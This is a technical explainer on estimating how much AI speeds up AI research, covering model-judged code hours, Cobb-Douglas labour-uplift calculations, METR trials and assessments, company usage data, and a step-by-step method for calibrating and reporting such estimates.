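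Estimates of serial acceleration differ even for one company at about the same time. Redwood Research guessed, with little confidence, a figure of about 1.55 for Anthropic's staff using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is based on code from the second quarter of that year.

### From labour to progress

Cotra worked backward from the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic and asked how much uplift AI would have to give researchers to cause it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

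Capabilities improve partly because companies train models with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Cotra assumes that AI has not made training compute grow faster, so better methods must account for the whole doubling, which means they must improve more than twice as fast. If methods previously accounted for two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast (⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2). If they accounted for half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

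Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which the two are about equally important, and that AI has not increased the computing power for experiments. Labour then has an exponent of 0.5, so the labour uplift must be the square of the speedup in methods. This puts the labour uplift between 4 and 9.

The last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift may be about 10, though much higher and lower figures are also plausible. This is a serial uplift, as if researchers had ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

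The exponent on labour strongly affects the answer. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. In the table below, methods supply two-thirds of progress, experiment compute stays on its old trend, and ideas do not get harder to find.

| Exponent on labour | Labour uplift needed to double progress | Research acceleration from a labour uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
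| 0.55 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 1.3 |

Kwa's figure of about 1.8 for research and development uses the exponent of 0.55 but leaves out the one-third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Including that third reduces the acceleration to about 1.5.

Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed was much higher. It said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was the fourfold gain its staff reported. This would imply an exponent of about 0.25. Redwood Research is very sceptical of the 40-fold figure, but notes that the staff survey may not have measured serial acceleration.

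A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that enough labour could produce any amount of progress on a fixed number of chips. Redwood Research relies on its formula only for increases below about 30-fold. The researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 considered a more extreme case, in which each employee has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power grows as usual. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If methods supply two-thirds of progress, those guesses imply exponents from about 0.13 to 0.5. The low exponents may partly reflect the smaller benefit of parallel work. The sample was only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks.

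Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company would also have a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more chips. If experiment compute rises in proportion to labour, a labour uplift of only 2.5 makes methods improve 2.5 times as fast and doubles overall progress. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of about 80% to less than half. Whether to count the extra chips as an effect of AI depends on whether the company would have bought them anyway.

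The labour uplift required also depends on the size of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If the exponent is 0.5 and methods supply two-thirds of progress, that acceleration would require a labour uplift of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for a doubling.

### How much acceleration fits one total

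Suppose researchers at an AI company work eight hours a day and merge code worth 32 judged hours per person per day. Dividing 32 by 8 suggests they are four times as productive. The cases below instead use the Cobb-Douglas formulas to estimate the code's effect on the speed of research, assuming that AI doesn't help with other work, experiment compute stays on its old trend, and methods supply two-thirds of progress.

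| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged hours per day | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Value of that code, in hours of work before AI | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Share of time spent coding before AI | one-third | half | two-thirds |
| Rise in code, adjusted for value | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Labour uplift | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Exponent on labour | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Research acceleration | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

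In the low case, the judge's estimates are double the true hours and half of the real work has no value. None of the assumptions in the low or high case is absurd, yet the same 32 judged hours could mean that research is going 8% or 87% faster. The true figure could also fall outside this range. If the company in the high case also doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, research acceleration would be 2.2 with no change in judged hours. If much of the code came from agents working in parallel, all three figures would be too high.

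If AI raised labour uplift to 10 through coding alone, and coding used to take half the time, researchers would have to produce 100 times as much code of the same value, or 400 judged hours per person per day in this example. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output for the second quarter of 2026. With that rise, an uplift of 4, the bottom of Cotra's range, would require researchers to get twice as much of their other work done, and an uplift of 10 would require 12.5 times as much. Unless code output has grown enormously since then, an uplift near 10 would have to come largely from faster work on choosing, designing and interpreting experiments, most of which never appears in a commit.

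## Comparing the estimates with other evidence of speedup

Judged hours leave out work that never reaches a commit, so estimating how much AI speeds up research requires other evidence too. Researchers and AI companies have published trials, surveys, usage statistics and benchmark trends, whose results for 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain. Most measure something other than what a model judge estimates. A few, like judged hours, rely on a model's estimates of human time, so their agreement with judged hours would prove little.

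### Trials with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks of their own in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers therefore believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI when they had worked 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

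A trial like this measures the same thing as the time savings factor, but it uses recorded times for both sides of the comparison instead of a model's estimate for one, so it is the best kind of evidence for showing that a time savings factor is wrong. The 2025 result can't show that current figures are wrong, because the models in the trial are long out of date. But it helps to interpret the start of Epoch AI's series, which begins in April 2025, while the trial was running. If AI saved experienced developers little or no time that spring, the first quarters of the Codex data may be close to the AI-free baseline that Epoch AI lacks. However, OpenAI's engineers were building a coding agent and may have benefited more from one than the developers in the trial did.

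METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, so they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

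METR calls these results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. The trial lost developers who refused to work without AI. It also lost tasks that had already been submitted, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were those that would have taken longest without AI, the trial understates the time AI saves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Recorded times also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

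According to METR, these problems seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But a few tasks can account for most of the time saved. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer keeps the two large tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no speedup.

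The trials could still provide a direct test of a model judge. Both recorded how long developers took to finish tasks without AI, and METR has published the data. Anyone who could match those times to the merged changes could have a judge estimate the hours from the code, then compare its estimates with the recorded times. This would test the judge on ordinary open-source software, not on AI research code.

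### The same task with two different models

To avoid the selection problem, METR gave everyone in a pilot published in November 2026 the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

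This figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast at this task as working by hand if Opus 4.6 already made them twice as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all. The pilot is therefore more useful for checking a trend in judged hours than for checking a time savings factor.

The 1.8 also depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours. People with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, but only get to 18 after the full eight. They reach 20 minutes 1.8 times as fast, yet their final script takes only 10% less time to run. Which comparison matters depends on whether the team would have stopped at 20 minutes. The pilot also counted human time, so a model that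 works longer on its own between instructions could look faster without finishing any sooner.

The task is much closer to AI research than most of the evidence on coding speed is. If a judge's estimates also rose 1.8-fold between the two models, that would be encouraging, but only if the judge had scored similar work.

### What staff report

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much its models increase their productivity. For Claude Opus 4.5, the median answer was a factor of 2 and the mean was above 3, according to a forum post by wunan, who suspects the answers are inflated. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of 2 for Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean of 4 for Mythos Preview.

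These figures are different kinds of average, so they do not show a doubling from one model to the next. If five people answer 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2 and 8, the median is 2, the geometric mean is about 2.4 and the ordinary mean is 3. A few very high answers can raise both means while leaving the median unchanged.

METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poor framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, which matters in a small survey because one answer out of 20, for example, is worth five percentage points. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

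Another difficulty is that "productivity" can mean speed or value. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported larger gains in speed than in value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Anthropic has said that it takes the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview seriously and that the figure fits its experience, but Redwood Research questions how far this is the company's official view.

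Agreement between a survey and a model judge would be weak confirmation, because both rely on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. The developers in the 2025 trial had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, their estimated fourfold gain would actually be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to them, since they use better models and have had more practice with them.

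### What the companies count

According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the top tenth were spending more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that by November the most expensive users were spending $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably expects the work to be worth the money, but these figures measure only cost, and an agent that fails after six hours costs as much as one that succeeds.

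Agent running time is no better as a measure of research speed. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as long. Research can't have sped up by the same proportion over a single summer.

The number of experiments measures research more directly, but it doesn't show how useful the experiments were. OpenAI's count per active experimenter reached its record in August, when security restrictions disrupted work on its most capable model, Astra. In the week after 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers gave more computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The count would be the same whether the experiments they ran instead were just as valuable or merely the best ones still allowed. Task substitution creates the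 same problem for judged hours.

OpenAI's observations suggest that agents save researchers time on troubleshooting, which judged hours tend to miss because it may leave little or no code behind. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, people haven't moved their questions to another channel run by humans. It hasn't estimated how much troubleshooting time agents save.

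OpenAI's success rates partly depend on a model judge. For its September report, the company used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines agent sessions. The company grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

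If the November groups also come from a model's estimates, an error in the scale of those estimates would put tasks in the wrong group. For example, if the model estimated twice the true time for every task, the tasks labelled as two to four hours would really take one to two. Agents would probably do worse on tasks that really take two to four hours. Comparing these success rates with hours estimated by a similar model wouldn't reveal the error, because both would contain it.

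The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include much of the most exploratory research. And in the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November report lists lines of code changed, research experiments, and the company's own capabilities index as outputs. Only the index measures whether the models got better. The code and experiments that engineers produce are inputs to the research.

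In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the best-known of the company's results.

A 26% share can't be converted directly into a speedup. If Anthropic's staff did as much as they would have without AI and Claude's work was additional, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times as high. If Claude also made the staff's own 74% faster, total output could be several times as high. If Claude mostly did work of little value, there might be hardly any gain.

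The percentage also depends on whether it counts tasks, agent running time or judged hours, which could give three different shares for the same month's work. A share of judged hours would include the judge's errors. For any of these units, a person or model must also decide which work Claude "led", and if a model decides, the share depends on a model's judgment even if it doesn't use judged hours.

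### How fast the models improve

Benchmark scores don't require anyone to estimate how long work would have taken by hand, so they depend less on a model judge than most of the company data does. They also come closer to measuring research acceleration.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval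 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

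Outsiders can't fully check this judgment because Anthropic redacted key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

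Anthropic's own estimates were similar but slightly lower. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version says that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gives a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the company's models of 15 July might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

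METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Reasoning models could be one of those causes. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of capabilities, seemingly because reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Steady progress can also look like acceleration if the baseline includes an earlier, slower period. Suppose progress ran at a rate of 1 for the first half of METR's baseline period and 2.5 for the second half, an average of 1.75. If it continued at 2.5, it would be 1.4 times as fast as the baseline without any further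 help from AI.

Changes in the mix of companies can have a similar effect. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth would have sped up even if neither company grew faster.

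Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips or good ideas will soon cancel the gains from faster coding, but it does not show that the gains so far came from coding. Judged hours and benchmark scores both rose in 2026, but so did spending on agents and OpenAI's supply of computing power, so the shared timing is only weak evidence that one caused the other. It would be more informative if judged hours rose tenfold while capabilities stayed on their old trend, because that would suggest that most of the extra code did little for research.

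### The findings side by side

| Evidence | What it measures | Who or what | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Speed with AI ÷ speed without | 16 open-source developers | February–June 2025 | 0.84 |
| METR's second trial | Speed with AI ÷ speed without | 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.2 |
| METR's second trial | Speed with AI ÷ speed without | 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 |
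| METR's transcripts | Judged hours ÷ time spent | Seven METR staff | January 2026 | 2.1 to 11.6 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Reported gain in productivity | Users of Mythos Preview | 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic's code count | Lines merged per person, against 2021–2024 | Code contributors | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| OpenAI's usage data | Agent running time ÷ human working time | Research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 |
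| OpenAI's success rate | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone | Research tasks | November 2026 | 46% |
| Anthropic's AI-led share | Research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | September 2026 | 26% |
| METR's fixed task | Speed with Fable 5 ÷ speed with Opus 4.6 | Pilot participants | November 2026 | 1.8 |
| METR's assessment | Growth of capabilities index ÷ earlier growth | Anthropic's models | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |
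| METR's assessment | Growth of capabilities index ÷ earlier growth | All developers' models | Since October 2025 | 1.4 |

The time savings factors from METR's transcripts depend directly on a model judge. OpenAI's success rate may depend on one too, because OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The trials, the fixed-task pilot, the code count and the capabilities index don't use model-judged hours.

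The ratios also have different baselines. A trial or a staff survey compares work with AI to work without it, whereas METR's assessment compares two periods in which researchers already had AI. If AI had made research 1.2 times as fast throughout the earlier period and now made it 2.4 times as fast, an assessment of this kind would show a doubling.

### Why a factor of 10 and a factor of 2 can both be right

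One of the seven people in METR's transcript study had a time savings factor above 10, while Anthropic's models seem to be improving only about twice as fast. Even if that factor were accurate and every researcher had a similar one, the two figures could be consistent.

Suppose a researcher spends half the day working with agents on tasks that would have taken ten times as long by hand, and the other half on work that AI doesn't help with. The day's work would have taken 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 days without AI. But if task substitution makes the assisted work worth only half the time it would have taken by hand, the day is worth 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 days of work without AI.

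If the exponent on labour is 0.55 and better methods account for two-thirds of progress, tripling the value of labour makes methods improve about 1.8 times as fast and capabilities about 1.55 times as fast. If the company has also doubled its computing power for experiments relative to the old trend, capabilities improve twice as fast. The judge's estimate of a tenfold speedup on assisted tasks can therefore be correct even if capabilities improve only twice as fast.

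The factor of 10 in METR's transcripts and the 10 in Cotra's calculation do not confirm each other, because they are different quantities. METR's factor covers only the work one person did with an agent. Cotra's 10 is the labour uplift, across all of a researcher's work, that might be needed to double the pace of progress.

The trials are harder to reconcile with the faster progress. If AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, the same formula requires a labour uplift of about 4.2. The returning developers in METR's second trial were only 1.2 times as fast with AI, and people were 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Multiplying these two speedups gives 2.2, about half of what the formula requires.

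Several things could explain the gap. The second trial began with tools older than Opus 4.6, so the product leaves out any improvement between those tools and Opus 4.6. The trial also missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and Anthropic's staff may have been using models stronger than Fable 5. AI may also have helped them with parts of research that none of these studies tested. Alternatively, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, and extra computing power for experiments or a slow baseline period may have caused more.

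## How to run and report a sound estimate

Researchers can measure or remove many of the errors in judged hours, but they have to make several decisions before they see any results. The steps below, listed in order, are for a team that wants to know whether AI has raised its engineers' output.

### Before scoring

The first step is to write the claim as a single sentence with units, such as "judged hours per engineer per working week in the second quarter of 2026, divided by the same figure for the second quarter of 2025". This example is a claim about a trend, so it doesn't need the judge's scale to be right. If two colleagues would calculate different numbers from the sentence, it is too vague. If the team rewrites the claim after seeing the results, the report should include both versions.

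The team should then keep the judge's version and the prompt the same throughout. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) warns that changing one word of a prompt can have unforeseen effects, and recommends repeated runs because a model's answers vary. The team should score old and new work together in random order, and score the same 50 items at the start and end. If the two sets of scores differ by more than a few percent on average, the provider may have changed the model, and the team should score everything again.

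The unit of work should not depend on how engineers divide the work. Pull requests are a poor unit because a compressing judge gives the same work more total hours when it is split into smaller pieces. A better unit is everything merged for one ticket, however many pull requests it took, with hours totaled by week instead of by day. Companies also usually record time by ticket, so the same unit works for calibration. If the number of tickets per person rises while the typical ticket gets smaller, engineers may be splitting the same work into more tickets, which would inflate the estimate.

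Finally, the team should hide who did the work and when. Epoch AI's judges see each pull request's number, which reveals roughly when it was opened, and commit messages that may name an AI tool. Those clues could lead a judge to assign more hours to recent work simply on the assumption that AI has produced more. The team can remove names, dates and numbers, and have one model rewrite all the descriptions in the same plain style. To check whether this worked, the team can have the judge guess the year of each change and whether an agent wrote it. If the guesses are much better than chance, the code itself still reveals this information, and the team should say so in its report.

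### Calibrate on timed work

Calibration requires timing people as they complete a random sample of tickets without AI. These times are getting harder to collect as more developers refuse to work without AI, but a company can ask for much less than a full trial requires, perhaps one ticket per engineer per month.

The team should choose at random which tickets people do by hand, or people will pick the easy ones. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, recommends that people estimate each task before learning whether they may use AI on it, because expecting to use AI changes the estimate. The team can also use these forecasts to check the judge's calibration, by sorting tickets into short, medium and long by forecast and comparing the judge's hours with the recorded hours in each group. Sorting by recorded time instead can make the judge's estimates look more compressed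 than they are. The forecasts only have to be roughly right. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The sample should also cover each main kind of work, such as bug fixes, new features and experiment code.

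Two signs of a bad sample are that engineers abandon many of the tickets they were supposed to do by hand and that many recorded times exactly match the forecasts. In Shore's plot of 112 tasks from the development of the video game *Star Citizen*, about one in six took exactly as long as estimated. Shore thinks the work expanded to fill the time, but people may also have copied the estimate into the log.

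### How many timed tasks

Apart from that cluster, the ratios of actual to estimated time in Shore's data follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If a judge's errors do too, the number of timed tasks needed to detect a bias is roughly:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* ÷ ln *b*)²

Here *b* is the bias to detect, which is 2 if the judge's estimates are typically double the true hours, and *s* is the standard deviation of the errors in natural logarithms. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. If individual errors are typically a factor of two, *s* is 0.69 and *n* is 8. If they are typically a factor of three, *s* is 1.10 and *n* is 20.

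These numbers are small because a twofold bias is large, but they assume that every task is independent. In Cognition's data, 58% of the variation in errors was between users. With *m* tasks per person, the team therefore has to multiply *n* by 1 + 0.58 × (*m* − 1). At five tasks each, the team would need about 65 tasks from 13 people instead of 20 independent tasks. Even at 50 tasks each, it would need 12 people, so recruiting more engineers helps more than timing more tasks by the same ones. The 58% may be too high for recorded times, because it includes differences in how users guess.

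By this calculation, METR's 34 staff estimates, from at most five people, are equivalent to no more than about eight independent ones. METR's first trial included 110 tasks completed without AI. If the 16 developers each did a similar number, those tasks are equivalent to about 25 independent ones, which would be just enough to detect a twofold bias on ordinary open-source work.

Correcting a bias takes more data than detecting it. Suppose individual estimates are typically off by a factor of three, and a team measures a bias of 2 on 20 independent tasks. The true bias could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2. Measuring it to within a factor of 1.25 takes about 93 independent tasks. A bias that differs between types of task could also distort a trend. To find out whether the bias is twice as large for new features as for bug fixes, the team needs about 40 of each.

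### Which accuracy figures to report

Effort researchers have long summarised accuracy with the *mean magnitude of relative error* (MMRE), which divides the size of each task's error by the actual time and averages the results. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation*, show that MMRE favours judges that give too few hours, because the relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 100%, even if the estimate is zero. An estimate of 100 hours for a 10-hour project has a relative error of 900%, while an estimate of 10 hours for a 100-hour project has a relative error of only 90%, although both are 90 hours out.

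Another common figure is the share of estimates within 25% of the actual time, but it doesn't distinguish a miss of 26% from a miss of 260%. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) argue in *What accuracy statistics really measure* that neither figure measures accuracy. They recommend dividing each estimate by the actual time and reporting the distribution of these ratios, with separate tests for bias (whether the ratios centre on 1) and spread.

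Whether estimates look too high or too low overall depends on the type of average. When Kitchenham and colleagues fitted a formula to 81 software projects on a logarithmic scale, the ratios of estimated to actual effort had a mean of 1.25, a geometric mean of 1.00 and a median of 0.90. For judged hours, the most relevant figure is the total estimated time divided by the total recorded time, because researchers go on to report totals. They should publish this figure with a plot of the individual ratios.

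The judge should also do better than guessing. Shepperd and MacDonell make a random guess by giving each task the actual time of another task in the set. They then calculate:

standardised accuracy = (1 − judge's average error in hours ÷ average error of random guesses) × 100%

A score of zero means a method does no better than guessing. On this scale, the two methods compared in an earlier study that Shepperd co-wrote scored −17% and −3%. The study had reported that one method was better than the other, but not that both did worse than guessing. Because the dataset had only 16 projects, a method had to score about 26% before luck became an unlikely explanation.

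A judge whose estimates were all double the true hours could have a standardised accuracy near zero even if it ranked the tasks perfectly. The team should therefore correct the scale of the estimates first, then calculate standardised accuracy on tasks it didn't use for the correction. If the score is still near zero, the judge adds nothing for that kind of work.

### Score work from before AI

The next test is to run the whole procedure on code written before AI coding tools existed, such as commits from 2015 to 2020. Nobody needs to have timed this work, because the team knows roughly how much a person can do in a day. The Codex repository is too recent, so the test needs an older project with full-time staff and similar merging habits, preferably one of the company's own.

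Researchers should divide the judged hours by all working days, not only days with commits. Otherwise, someone who commits on two days out of five would seem to work 2.5 times as much as they do. If about half of an engineer's day goes into code changes, as in the telephone software that Graves and Mockus studied, the average should be around 4 judged hours a day. An average above 8 would mean that the judge's estimates are too high, that the project imported code from elsewhere, or that the count of engineers is too low. An average of 1 would suggest that the estimates are too low or that most of the work left no code behind.

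Single days can look impossible even when the average is plausible. If 3% of days in 2018 contain more than 24 judged hours of work, then 8% in 2026 is much weaker evidence of an AI speedup than if the 2018 share had been zero.

Judged hours per working day should also stay about level from 2015 to 2020. If they rise, the judge may be giving more hours to newer styles of code, or better libraries and tools may have made engineers more productive. AI didn't cause the rise in either case, so the team should remove that earlier growth rate from the later trend. For example, if judged hours rose by 8% a year before AI and then tripled in two years, the increase left to explain is 3 ÷ 1.08², or about 2.6-fold.

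Passing this test doesn't validate the estimates for code that agents wrote, because the sample contained none. Old public code may also have been in the judge's training data, so a private repository is a better test.

### Try to break the trend

A team that finds a rise should try to make it disappear.

A team can split some large changes into smaller working pieces, combine some small ones, and score both versions. If the total estimated effort differs by more than about 10%, the trend is unreliable unless the typical size of a change has stayed the same.

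The padding test works best in reverse, on real code. A model can delete every unnecessary line from the code for 50 old tickets and 50 new ones, leaving useful tests in place because they take a person time to write. After running the tests to confirm that the code still works, score it again and compare how far the estimates fall in each group. If the old estimates fall by 10% and the new ones by 30%, padding has inflated the measured growth by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3.

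The team should then calculate the trend separately for each judge, and again with each possible baseline quarter. If the result varies greatly with the baseline quarter, as it does in the Codex data, the team needs a longer baseline.

Even if the rise is real, AI may not be the cause. Shore points out that companies often improve their processes while they adopt AI, for instance by putting developers in closer touch with the people who request the software. To separate the two effects, Shore recommends doing some tasks with AI and some without in the same period, using the improved process for both.

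### What to publish

The report should show the new total beside a figure for only the kinds of work the team already did in the baseline period, because the total includes in full work that is only worth doing with AI. It should also give the share of work that nobody would have done without AI. The clearest way to measure this share is to ask engineers about a random sample of merged tickets, one at a time, and weight each answer by the ticket's judged hours.

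Hours actually spent should include reading the agent's code, fixing its mistakes and reviewing other people's changes. Chen and Stratton found that review took longer after firms adopted AI agents, so leaving it out would make AI look more helpful than it is. METR's judge rightly assigns no hours to setting up agents, because nobody would do that work without AI, but the time people spend on it should still count as hours spent.

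The result should be a range covering the reasonable choices of judge, baseline and correction, like the one METR gave in its assessment of Anthropic. Outsiders can check more of the work if the team also publishes the prompt and the pairs of estimated and recorded times. METR published example transcripts with both the staff's estimates and the judge's.

### A fivefold claim, corrected

In a hypothetical example, an AI lab reports that its engineers' output rose from 6 model-judged hours per working day in the second quarter of 2025 to 30 a year later, and concludes that its research is moving five times as fast. A reviewer gets the data and applies the corrections one at a time.

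| After this correction | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| Same judge for both years | 7.5 | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| Baseline averaged over four quarters | 8.0 | 30.0 | 3.75 |
| Pull requests grouped by ticket | 7.5 | 24.0 | 3.2 |
| Unnecessary lines removed | 7.2 | 19.8 | 2.75 |
| Scale corrected with timed tasks | 4.8 | 13.2 | 2.75 |
| Only work people would have done anyway | 4.8 | 8.4 | 1.75 |

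The lab had scored each year's work with the newest model at the time, and the 2026 model estimates more hours for the same code. The baseline quarter was also unusually quiet. Grouping by ticket lowers the 2026 figure more than the earlier one because agents had led the engineers to merge many small pull requests.

On timed tasks, the judge's estimates add up to 1.5 times the recorded hours. Dividing the estimates by 1.5 lowers both levels but leaves the rise at a factor of 2.75. The test on old code supports this correction, since it reduces the estimate for the lab's work from 2018 to 2020 from a steady 7.2 hours a day to a more plausible 4.8.

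Engineers then say that about 36% of the judged hours in 2026 went into work nobody would have done without AI. Output per person rose by a factor of 1.75 if that work is given no value, and 2.75 if it is given full value. The three judges also disagree about how much the total rose, with factors ranging from 2.4 to 3.1. Applying that spread to both figures gives a range of about 1.5 to 3.1 for the rise in output per person.

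Time logs show that engineers now spend 6 hours a day on coding, review and managing agents, up from 5, because they work an hour longer each day. Output per hour of this work has therefore risen by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

None of these figures measures the speed of research. Suppose that coding used to take half of the engineers' time, AI helps with nothing else, and experiment compute stays on its old trend. Suppose also that the exponent on labour is 0.55 and two-thirds of progress comes from better methods. If output per person rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.1, research would then be about 8% to 24% faster than a year earlier. To defend a larger number, the lab would need evidence from outside its commits, such as faster experiment design or a steeper rise in what its models can do.
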